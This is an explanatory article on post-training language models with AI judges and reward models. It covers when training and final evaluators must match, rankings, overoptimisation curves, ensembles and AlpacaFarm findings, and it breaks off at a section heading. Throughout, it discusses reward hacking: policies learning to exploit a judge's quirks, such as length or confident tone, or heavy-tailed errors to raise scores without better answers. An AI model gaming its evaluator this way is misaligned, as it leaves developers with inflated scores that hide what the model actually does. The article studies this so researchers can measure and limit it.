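# Training against one AI judge and being graded by another: whether the evaluators must match and whether rankings carry over

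## What do the training evaluator and the final evaluator do, and what would transfer between them mean?

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from predicting the next word in a huge body of text. To make it a good assistant, developers train it further. The model writes answers, an evaluator scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In mathematics or programming, the evaluator can be a program that checks the result. For open-ended requests, such as advice or a summary, no such program exists, so a person or another model has to score the answers. Developers face the same problem after training, when they want to know whether the new model is better than the old one.

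The *training evaluator* provides the scores used to train a model, which is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. The *final evaluator* provides the verdict that researchers report as the result. Both evaluators are now often language models, frequently OpenAI's GPT-4 or a successor. One question about transfer is whether the two must match, or whether one must at least have learned from the other, for an improvement to count. Another is whether a different judge, or a group of people, would rank a set of models in the same order as the first judge.

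Originally, people provided both the training preferences and the final grades. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the classic recipe in three steps: train a model that can follow requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this recipe at OpenAI to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired 40 contractors to rank answers and trained on the rankings. Contractors then graded the results and preferred the largest InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. These graders had also supplied the reward model's training data, which raised the question of whether the result depended on using the same people for both. Ouyang and colleagues therefore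 also tested labellers who had supplied no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

### One prompt, from answer to verdict

Human annotation is slow and expensive, so *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a test bed in which language models replace the human annotators at about a fiftieth of the cost. One of its prompts is "What are the five most common causes of stress among people?" The policy, a small model (LLaMA 7B) with some training in following instructions, lists work, money, relationships, health and family in one line.

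For training, the policy writes two answers to each prompt and an annotator picks the better one. That choice is a *preference label*. A *reward model* then learns from thousands of such labels to give any answer a number. The usual formula, known as Bradley–Terry, turns two numbers into a predicted preference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r is the reward model's score. A lead of one point means a 73% chance that the annotator prefers A, and a lead of two points means 88%.

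Developers can use the scores for *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the policy unchanged. They can also use them for *reinforcement learning*, which trains the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting policy. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the labels, raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one, so its training evaluator is the person or model that chose between the answers.

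After reinforcement learning, the policy answers the stress question with a numbered list and a sentence or two of explanation for each cause. The final evaluator judges whether that is better. In AlpacaFarm, it compares the new answer with one from Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, and repeats this over 805 instructions. The policy's *win rate* is the share of these comparisons it wins. Reinforcement learning raised it from 36.7% to 46.8% when simulated annotators did both the labelling and the grading. We can't tell from those numbers alone whether a different evaluator would find any improvement.

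An *LLM judge* is a language model instructed to evaluate answers. It can do the labelling, the scoring or the final grading. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, distinguish judges that compare two answers from judges that grade one answer at a time, and expect single grades to change more when the judge model changes. Reward models always score one answer at a time, and *JudgeBench* (2024) counts the answer with the higher score as the preferred one. An LLM judge can contradict itself across the two formats. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, point out that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, yet not prefer the first when comparing them side by side.

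"The same judge" is therefore an ambiguous phrase, because the same model can be asked for its judgments in different formats. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) asked the same language models for a score from 0 to 100, a label from "very bad" to "very good", a yes or no, and a comparison with a fixed reference answer. The format affected the quality of the resulting rankings nearly as much as the choice of model did.

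A judge may also work from a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt and gave essential ones a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. In one version of their method, the judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If a rubric had one criterion of each kind, an answer that missed only the important one would get 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a variant that gives undesirable properties negative weights, and an answer earns credit by avoiding them.

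Three benchmarks with LLM judges recur in this literature. The version of AlpacaEval described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) uses 805 instructions and measures how often a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo prefers a model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's own. MT-Bench (Zheng and colleagues) has 80 multi-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics, graded by a model such as GPT-4. Arena-Hard (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*) uses 500 difficult prompts and has an LLM judge compare each answer with a baseline model's. Its prompts come from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. These votes are often used as the human standard for checking LLM judges.

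### Four ways to pair the evaluators

The easiest arrangement to set up uses the same judge for training and final grading. Gunjal and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to score answers during training and again to grade the finished policies on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations. Their best policy scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on the judge's plain 1-to-10 ratings. That figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from better medical answers and how much from a closer fit to gpt-4o-mini's grading. Two details suggest better answers. The final grading used physicians' rubrics, whereas language models had written the main training rubrics. A parallel set of policies for science questions also improved by up to 7% on a multiple-choice test with an answer key.

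*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) also uses one judge throughout, but applies it to questions outside the training set. This can reveal whether a policy has improved only on the questions it practised, but it doesn't test whether a second judge would find the improvement. The paper acknowledges that it has no cross-judge measurements yet. The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* illustrates the circularity with BM25, a classic keyword-search method that gets a perfect score if its own top 20 results are defined as the relevant documents. The paper accepts that search systems with a built-in LLM judge do improve by human assessment, but objects to letting that judge rank them afterwards.

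In another arrangement, the training evaluator learns to predict the final evaluator's verdicts. A training run needs a score for every sampled answer (Gunjal and colleagues drew 16 per prompt), and a large judge may be too slow or expensive for that, so researchers collect a limited number of its verdicts and train a smaller evaluator on them. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) does this with small judges of 1.7 billion parameters. Its *gold judge*, the stronger evaluator that the experiment treats as the standard whether or not its verdicts are right, is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. AlpacaFarm also used this arrangement. Its reward model learned from 13 simulated annotators, with a quarter of their labels flipped at random to imitate human inconsistency, and the same 13 did the final grading without the flips. The trained evaluator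 never matches the final one perfectly, and a policy may learn to exploit the differences, raising its training score without giving better answers (*reward hacking*).

A third possibility is that the two evaluators are unrelated. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a policy trained on rubric scores and then graded by a different model, GPT-5.4-mini. A judge that played no part in the training is called a *held-out judge*. The result pointed the same way as the original one, but the second grading also used newly generated answers. Because both the judge and the answers changed, the check is inconclusive, as the paper acknowledges.

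Finally, people can grade the trained model, whichever evaluator was used in training. Human grading comes closest to measuring what developers usually care about, but it costs the most. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers $242 to evaluate a single model on 805 instructions, while their simulated annotators cost about $12 per thousand comparisons. Different groups of people, such as the InstructGPT contractors, a website's anonymous voters and a panel of physicians, may well want different things from an answer.

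### Gains, rankings and raw scores

*Gain transfer* means that if the training evaluator rates a policy higher after training than before, another evaluator does too. *Ranking transfer* means that two evaluators put the same set of systems in the same order. Neither requires the evaluators to give the same scores.

The following invented win rates, in per cent against a fixed reference model, are for a policy before training and for three versions of it trained by different methods.

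| System | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 30 | 52 |
| Method 1 | 58 | 38 | 62 |
| Method 2 | 61 | 41 | 60 |
| Method 3 | 64 | 44 | 61 |

Judge B scores every system 20 points lower than Judge A, so the ranking and the gains from training are the same under both. Method 3, for example, adds 14 points under either judge. But the method 3 policy beats the reference model under A (64%) and not under B (44%). Judge C's scores are always within four points of A's, yet C ranks method 1 first among the trained versions, while A ranks it last. All three methods still beat the untrained policy under C. Switching from A to C therefore doesn't change the conclusion that training helped, but it does change which method ranks best.

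Such a constant offset would be harmless in a training evaluator as well. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same amount to both leaves the predicted preference unchanged. Common reinforcement learning methods also compare each answer with others to the same prompt, so the offset cancels.

Real judges sometimes behave like Judge B, though less regularly. Dubois and colleagues had simulated annotators and crowdworkers grade four existing models. The win rates were 79% and 70% respectively for GPT-4, 61% and 53% for ChatGPT, 24% and 33% for the older Davinci001, and 11% and 7% for the untuned LLaMA 7B. Both groups ranked the models in the same order, but their win rates differed by up to 9 points, and the simulated annotators gave the higher rate to every model except Davinci001. *Judging the Judges* (2025) reports a similar pattern in web search,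 where LLM judges rating the relevance of documents mostly agreed on the order of the search systems but differed considerably in how generously they scored.

### Single verdicts and the order of systems

Researchers can check a judge against people at two levels. *Verdict-level agreement* measures how often the judge picks the same answer as a person when comparing two answers. *System-level agreement* measures how closely the ranking produced by all the judge's verdicts matches the ranking produced by people's. Gera and colleagues explain that a judge can do well at one and badly at the other, because a ranking depends on which systems the errors favour as well as on how many errors there are.

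Suppose, for illustration, that people prefer system X to system Y on 60 prompts out of 100, and a judge gets 30% of its verdicts wrong at random. X keeps about 42 of its 60 wins and gains about 12 of Y's 40, for a total of 54. The judge still ranks X first, but the smaller margin means that more prompts are needed to be confident of the order. Suppose instead that people prefer X on only 52 prompts out of 100, and the judge makes just 5 errors, all in favour of Y. Y then wins 53 to 47, so the judge ranks the two systems in the wrong order despite being right on 95% of the prompts.

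At the system level the usual measure is *Kendall's tau*. Take every possible pair of systems and count the pairs that both evaluators put in the same order (C) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (D). With no ties,

tau = (C − D) / (C + D)

Tau is 1 when two evaluators rank the systems identically, −1 when their rankings are exactly reversed, and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. The four systems in the table above make six pairs. Judges A and B agree on all six, so their tau is 1. A and C agree on four and disagree on two, so their tau is (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33.

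*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared nine systems, which make 36 pairs. With that many pairs, a tau of 0.889 means that two pairs are in opposite orders in the two rankings, and 0.667 means that six are. With so few systems, a few close calls can change tau a lot, because a swap between two nearly equal systems lowers it as much as any other swap.

A high tau can also hide a reversal in the one comparison that matters, between a trained policy and its untrained predecessor. If the trained policy ranks just above its predecessor among nine systems and a second judge swaps only those two, tau is still 0.94, even though the second judge ranks the trained policy lower.

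## Why might the two evaluators need to match, and what does a mismatch cost in theory?

Suppose a developer trains a policy with a judge that rewards short answers, then grades it with a judge that rewards long ones, and the second judge finds no improvement. The training method may be weak, or it may have worked as intended and produced the short answers that the first judge rewarded. The developer can't tell which from the final win rate.

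The main argument for matching is that a policy can't be expected to satisfy preferences that its training never expressed. Researchers comparing two training algorithms therefore have a good reason to use the same evaluator for both training and grading. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) did so "to minimize discrepancy" between the two sets of preferences.

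A training reward is "unhackable" if raising it can never lower the true reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) report in *Correlated Proxies* that earlier work by Skalse and colleagues found that only a rescaled copy of the true reward meets this condition. So if the final evaluator defines success, a policy trained against any evaluator that isn't equivalent to it can gain on one while losing on the other. Laidlaw and colleagues consider the condition far too strict to be useful in practice, since almost every real reward fails it.

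The argument against matching is that the training judge's score will rise if the training works at all, whether the answers get better or the policy learns to produce something the judge overrates, such as a confident tone or length. A higher score from the same judge therefore doesn't show whether the answers improved.

Whether the two evaluators should match depends on the developer's goal. A developer who wants the highest possible final score should train on the final evaluator. This makes sense when that evaluator's verdict is itself the goal, for example when a company wants answers that follow its style guide and has a judge that applies the guide accurately. But researchers who report GPT-4's verdicts usually want to know what people would think of the answers. To support a claim that the answers improved, they need an evaluator whose quirks the policy had no chance to learn.

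### The price of a mismatch

A simple model shows how much a second judge would take off the reported gain. A policy writes n answers to a prompt, and judges A and B score each one:

A's score = q + s + a

B's score = q + s + b

Here q is the quality of the answer, s is a bias that both judges share (towards long answers, say), and a and b are each judge's private errors. All four vary independently from answer to answer and follow normal distributions. If the variance is 0.5 for q, 0.2 for s and 0.3 for each private error, each judge's scores have a variance of 1, and the correlation between the judges is the combined variance of q and s, 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

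Now let A pick the best of 16 answers. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so A reports a gain of 1.77 standard deviations over a randomly chosen answer. B's gain follows from a standard property of correlated normal variables: an answer that gets x from A gets 0.7x from B on average. Since the selection used nothing but A's score, this also holds for the winner, and B reports 0.7 × 1.77, or about 1.24. In general,

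gain in B's score = correlation × gain in A's score,

with both scores in standard deviations. The same reasoning divides A's gain among its three components in proportion to their variances.

| Component | Variance | Contribution to A's gain | Contribution to B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (q) | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Shared bias (s) | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A's private error (a) | 0.3 | 0.53 | none |
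| B's private error (b) | 0.3 | none | 0 |
| Total, before rounding | | 1.77 | 1.24 |

True quality rises by 0.88 on the judges' scale, half the increase in A's score. A perfect judge would have raised it by 1.25 with the same 16 answers.

If the developer had instead selected with B to match the final grader, B would have reported 1.77 rather than 1.24, but quality would still have risen by 0.88. Matching the evaluators would have added 0.53 to the reported result without improving the answers. If B made smaller errors than A, selecting with B would also improve the answers, whichever judge graded them.

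In this model, a mismatch shrinks a gain but can't reverse it, as long as the correlation is positive. If a second judge scores a policy lower after training, and the drop isn't due to chance, one of the model's assumptions has failed.

Switching from judge A to judge B lowers the measured gain from 1.77 to 1.24, which removes A's private error but not the bias the two judges share. That shared bias accounts for 0.35 of the remaining 1.24. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) use the same decomposition and prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal the shared bias, because relabeling some of the quality as shared error leaves every score unchanged. For example, a correlation of 0.7 between the judges could come from a quality variance of 0.7 and no shared bias, or from a quality variance of 0.1 and a bias variance of 0.6. The true gain would be 1.24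 in the first case and 0.18 in the second, but the scores would be the same in both. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as an answer key or human grades.

### From selecting answers to training a policy

The calculation so far covers best-of-n sampling. Reinforcement learning adds the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and the standard measure of that drift is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL. For a new policy P and a starting policy Q,

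KL = sum over all answers y of P(y) × log(P(y) / Q(y))

KL is zero when both policies give every answer the same probability, and it grows as P favours answers that were rare under Q. If training raises the share of answers with a numbered list from 50% to 90% and changes nothing else, KL is 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2), or about 0.37 nats, using natural logarithms. Best-of-n sampling also shifts the distribution of answers, by log n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

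Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the cost of a mismatch for this kind of training. If a developer finds the ideal policy for evaluator r, with λ as the weight of the KL penalty, a second evaluator r′ reports

gain under r′ = Cov(r′, exp(r/λ) / E[exp(r/λ)])

The covariance and the average E are over the starting policy's answers. The gain under the second evaluator is therefore larger the more its scores rise with r's, with high values of r counting exponentially more. For the two judges above with normally distributed scores, the formula gives a gain of 1/λ under A and 0.7/λ under B, so the correlation again determines how much of the gain carries over to B.

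In tests on summarisation and safety, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that DPO and two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, gained much less reward for a given KL divergence than the theoretical maximum. Best-of-n sampling came close to that maximum.

As λ shrinks, the result depends increasingly on the few answers with extreme scores, and an overall correlation is a poor guide to those answers.

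### Where the correlation misleads

Even for ordinary answers, researchers can easily use the wrong correlation to measure agreement between evaluators. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared GPT-5's scores with reference scores on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, with four answers to each. The correlation was 0.47 across all the answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Some prompts get poor answers from every model, and agreement about those raises the overall correlation but doesn't help anyone choose between two answers to the same prompt.

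When GPT-5 picked the best of four answers, it achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have. The normal model predicts 27%, which equals the within-prompt correlation. Some of the shortfall may come from GPT-5's coarse scores, which tied in about two-thirds of comparisons. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs of answers, having GPT-5 compare the two answers directly instead of scoring each one raised the share of improvement recovered from 21% to 61%.

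The assumption of normal errors matters more as n grows. With 64 candidates, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores, as Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?*. They work out what happens to quality for several kinds of error:

- With normal errors, quality keeps rising as n grows.
- With Laplace errors, whose extremes are more common, quality levels off.
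- With heavy-tailed errors, where huge mistakes are not very rare, quality eventually falls back to that of a randomly chosen answer, because the top score tends to go to the answer with the biggest error.
- If the errors are largest on bad answers, quality can end up below random choice, even when the errors are normal.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true reward can change as selection pressure grows: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Gui and colleagues looked for failures in public data on 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score was no worse than average. The six exceptions were all in code generation. With Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked at two candidates and had fallen 6 percentage points by 32. With three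 other reward models, correctness fell from the start, and the programs Starling-7B chose from 32 candidates were correct 16.5 percentage points less often than random picks. Such failures seem to be uncommon with 32 answers per prompt, but the data can't rule them out for larger numbers.

A KL penalty doesn't always protect against heavy-tailed errors in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with such errors, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, even though their answers are no better. Occasional, wildly overrated answers are enough, since a score of 10,000 on one answer in a thousand adds 10 to the average. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found mostly normal-looking scores, so they had no clear evidence of this problem in practice. Their more reassuring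 theorems assume that errors are independent of quality, which they doubt is true of real errors.

A policy can also start producing answers unlike those used to measure the correlation. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the reward model's training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher. The policy then writes answers much longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as occurring when a training reward correlates with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, but optimising it leaves the true reward lower than at the start. The 0.7 in the example likewise applies only to two judges scoring one set of answers, so it may change as training changes the answers.

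### Measuring the decline against a gold reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as optimisation continues. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against one of these *proxies* and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

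The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n sampling: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the early improvement and β the later decline. For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 candidates. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

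Larger proxies and more labels both gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty worked much like stopping training early, and it didn't raise the gold score the policy reached at a given KL.

Gao and colleagues connect the two constants, α and β, to different kinds of error. Independent normal noise makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward, by the same ratio of variances that gave 0.88 in the example, and α reflects this slower rise. Such noise can't make the gold reward fall. They attribute the fall, and so most of β, to policies that leave the range of the proxy's training data.

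The gold model supplied the proxy's labels, so the experiment didn't involve evaluators with differing preferences. The later study with gpt-oss-120b as its gold judge has the same basic design. Learning from the final evaluator therefore doesn't remove the harm from a mismatch, at least when the proxy is small and optimisation is strong. The design also can't detect errors in the gold model, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure any gap between the labels and what people actually want.

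They found no clean rule for how the gold reward depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September 2026. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they prove that

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of the gold reward, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit, K, reflects how far the policy may move. The second, log(1 + 2pM), reflects how much can be learned from the comparisons about which answers are good. Once K passes the second limit, further optimisation can't increase the guaranteed gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats.

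To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on different numbers of comparisons (M), from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold reward each reached. When the labels had no noise, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in that reward. For the smallest proxy, plain log M did almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%), so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for this exact formula. If the gain is proportional to the square root of log M, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%.

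More labels from the final evaluator should therefore reduce the harm from a mismatch, but with sharply diminishing returns. The experiments only involved selecting or reweighting answers from a fixed policy, so they don't show whether the rule holds once reinforcement learning produces new kinds of answer.

### Training on several judges at once

If private errors are the problem, a developer can average the scores of several judges. In the example, selecting with the mean of A and B raises quality by 0.96 instead of 0.88, and using an unlimited number of similar judges would raise it by 1.06. The shared bias would also contribute more, 0.42 instead of 0.35, because with less noise, selection acts more strongly on everything the judges have in common.

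Early results with groups of reward models, called *ensembles*, were encouraging. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with five proxies that differed only in their random seeds, and flipped a quarter of the labels, as in AlpacaFarm. Taking the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty when the five disagreed, prevented any decline under best-of-n sampling. Averaging the scores did not prevent a decline when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the two cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01, whereas a single reward model needed 0.2 and lost performance as a result. But the gold model had again supplied the labels, so the test provided little evidence about biases that the training labels share with the final evaluator.

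Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) reported in *Helping or Herding?* that optimising against one reward model can fail to improve the score from another trained on the same data. Using an ensemble of reward models reduced reward hacking, especially when the members came from separate pretraining runs, but some remained because all the members made similar errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a theoretical reason. As an ensemble grows, the result of training against it approaches the result of training on its members' average judgement, including any bias in that average.

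Afrin and Shihab estimated that their panels of four judges had about the same error as 1.5 independent judges. The true figure may be higher, because they measured errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel. In a separate test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using five judges instead of one raised the rate of selecting a correct answer by 2.8 percentage points. Using more judges had a clearer effect on how much the scores overstated quality.

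*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on the combined judgments of several models. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but late in training it kept rising while accuracy on GSM8K, measured against the answer key, fell.

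## Do models trained on GPT-4's preferences also win with human judges?

Researchers can use a language model's preferences to find out which training method works best, and then apply that method to human labels. They can also use the preferences to train the model they intend to release. AlpacaFarm (Dubois et al.) tested both uses, and only the first worked well.

They started from LLaMA 7B after *supervised fine-tuning*, which means training on example answers, here for 10,000 instructions. This model wrote two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions, and three kinds of annotator chose between them:

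- 16 crowdworkers, picked for their agreement with the authors on a qualification test
- the pool of 13 simulated annotators with its randomly flipped labels (five prompts for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and four for Davinci003)
- GPT-4 with one fixed prompt and no randomness

Either the crowdworkers or the pool (without the flips) then graded the trained models.

### The order of the training methods

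The team ran each method through two complete pipelines, one where the simulated pool supplied both the labels and the final grades, and one where people did both. The win rates below are in per cent.

| Method | Simulated pipeline | Human pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-1,024 sampling | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Supervised, 52,000 examples | 39.2 | 40.7 |
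| Supervised, 10,000 examples | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6 | 37.9 |

Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on its own best-of-n answers, and Binary FeedME fine-tunes it on the preferred answer from each labelled pair. The two supervised models used no preference labels.

Dubois and colleagues measured the agreement with Spearman's correlation, which runs from 1 to −1 like Kendall's tau. With d as the difference between a system's two ranks and n as the number of systems,

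rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

The pipelines' rankings differ only in the order of one neighbouring pair in the table, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and rho is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. Adding existing models such as GPT-4 and untuned LLaMA raises rho to 0.98, partly because most of those models are far enough apart to be easy to rank.

The disagreement in the table is over the two supervised models, where people preferred the one trained on 10,000 examples and the simulated pool preferred the one trained on 52,000. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so chance could explain this. The other mismatch is larger, with people putting PPO slightly ahead of ChatGPT (55.1% to 52.9%) and the simulated pool putting ChatGPT far ahead (61.4% to 46.8%). But these were two different PPO models, one trained on human labels and the other on the pool's. ChatGPT was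 also at a disadvantage, because the team had told it to stay under 1,000 characters and both kinds of annotator tend to favour longer answers. On AlpacaEval, ChatGPT without that limit won 89% of its comparisons and the PPO model won 44%.

The high correlation therefore means that a method that did well with simulated labels also did well after retraining on human ones. It shows little about how a finished model would do under a different judge, since the training and final evaluators matched within each pipeline. The team also left two methods out of the human pipeline because they had done badly in development, so we don't know whether people would have ranked them low too.

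### The gain of a trained model

Dubois and colleagues then had people grade PPO models that had learned from simulated labels.

| Source of the labels for PPO | Win rate with the simulated pool | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|
| None (before preference training) | 36.7% | 44% |
| Simulated pool | 46.8% | 43% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | not reported | 50% |
| People | not reported | 55% |

Training on the pool's labels added 10 points when the pool judged and none when people did. Sampling error could hide a human-judged gain of three or four points, but is unlikely to hide one of ten. Training on GPT-4's labels added 6 points when people judged, compared with 11 for human labels. In their summary of the project, Dubois and colleagues warn that this kind of transfer "can be brittle" and still falls short of retraining on human preferences.

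The ranking of methods could carry over even if the gain does not. To rank methods correctly, simulated labels only have to present a similar learning problem to human labels and be about as inconsistent. Each method is then trained again from scratch on human labels, so the simulated annotators' mistakes are replaced. A finished model that was trained on the simulated labels keeps what it learned from those mistakes.

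Dubois and colleagues describe a trade-off between simulating people closely and training good models. Random flips make the pool's labels about as inconsistent as people's, but they also weaken the training signal. If the pool prefers an answer 90% of the time, flipping a quarter of the labels reduces that to 70%, which keeps the same favourite but halves its margin over an even split.

Noise doesn't seem to fully explain this, though, because it should have reduced the gain under both evaluators, and the gain under the pool was still 10 points. The policy must have learned something that the pool preferred and people didn't. That probably wasn't length, since people chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the pool 64%. It probably wasn't lists either, since people favored them more than the pool did (69% against 63%). Ordinary agreement figures didn't reveal the problem, because the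 pool matched the majority vote of three people on 65% of comparisons, about as often as a single person did (66%).

### What a single GPT-4 prompt hid

GPT-4's labels produced the better model, but they were misleading for comparing training methods. With human labels and human grades, win rates rose as PPO ran longer or best-of-n drew more answers, and then fell. This is the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues had measured with a gold reward model. The noisy pool reproduced both this pattern and the human ranking of the methods. When the single GPT-4 prompt was used for both labelling and grading, win rates kept rising, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, the reverse of the human result.

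The likely reason is GPT-4's consistency. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one annotation differed from the majority of three others. The rate was 0.35 for people and 0.43 for the pool with flipped labels, but only 0.1 for the GPT-4 prompt. A reward model can learn such consistent preferences quite accurately, which leaves the policy fewer errors to exploit. Anything GPT-4 systematically overrates also goes undetected, because GPT-4 assigns the final grades.

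Further tests suggested that noise was the main cause. The 13 simulated annotators without flipped labels showed no decline either, while the GPT-4 prompt with flipped labels did. The team chose a 25% flip rate because it was the lowest they tried that produced overoptimisation, so the simulator's resemblance to people on this point was partly built in. Some settings didn't carry over between human and simulated labels. The KL penalty that worked for PPO was 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones.

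A researcher who uses GPT-4 for both training and grading could therefore conclude that more optimisation is always better, and keep optimising well past the point where people start to like the answers less.

### Imitating the judge instead

Sharma and colleagues found that models trained only to imitate GPT-4's answers did at least as well as models trained on GPT-4's preferences when GPT-4 was the judge. This happened even though the conditions favoured preference training, since GPT-4 used the same prompt template to provide the preferences and to grade the results.

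Sharma and colleagues took their instructions from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations with answers written by GPT-3.5. In the usual recipe, the policy first imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the instructions, then learned by DPO from GPT-4's preferences on the rest. This raised win rates by more than 10 points over imitating GPT-3.5 alone for some models, and the improvement was large for every base model except Llama 7B. But GPT-3.5, which supplied the answers, is a weaker model than GPT-4, which supplied the preferences. When they replaced GPT-3.5's answers with GPT-4's and skipped preference learning, every base model did at least as well as it had with the full recipe. Adding GPT-4's preferences after training on GPT-4's answers improved the policy little or not at all. The same was true when Claude supplied both the answers and the preferences.

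They illustrate a possible reason with an invented problem that has 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Preference learning improves the student, but it can only reinforce answers that the student already produces, and hardly any of those are as good as the teacher's. Imitating the teacher moves the student directly toward the teacher's level. If the student sometimes produced answers above the 80th percentile, preference learning could make it better than the teacher.

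The base model also mattered. Mistral 7B reached 71.1% when trained on preferences over its own answers and 68.5% when trained on preferences over Llama 7B's. Llama 7B reached only 45.0% with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's. Swapping the answers changed each model's result by just 2.6 percentage points, so Llama's poor result wasn't mainly due to training on preferences over its own answers.

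Sharma and colleagues conclude that the gains from AI feedback vary substantially with the base model, the critic and the evaluation protocol. Their design can't separate the effect of the critic from that of the evaluator, because they always switched both from GPT-4 to Claude together and never had either one grade a model that had learned from the other. No humans graded the models, and a judge's bias toward text that resembles its own could account for part of the success of imitation.

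They also caution against extending the result to human feedback. A crowdworker may write a short, careless answer and still recognise a thorough one, so a model can learn things from human preferences that it wouldn't learn from human-written examples. GPT-4, by contrast, writes good answers at least as easily as it compares them.

### AI labels and human labels, with people grading

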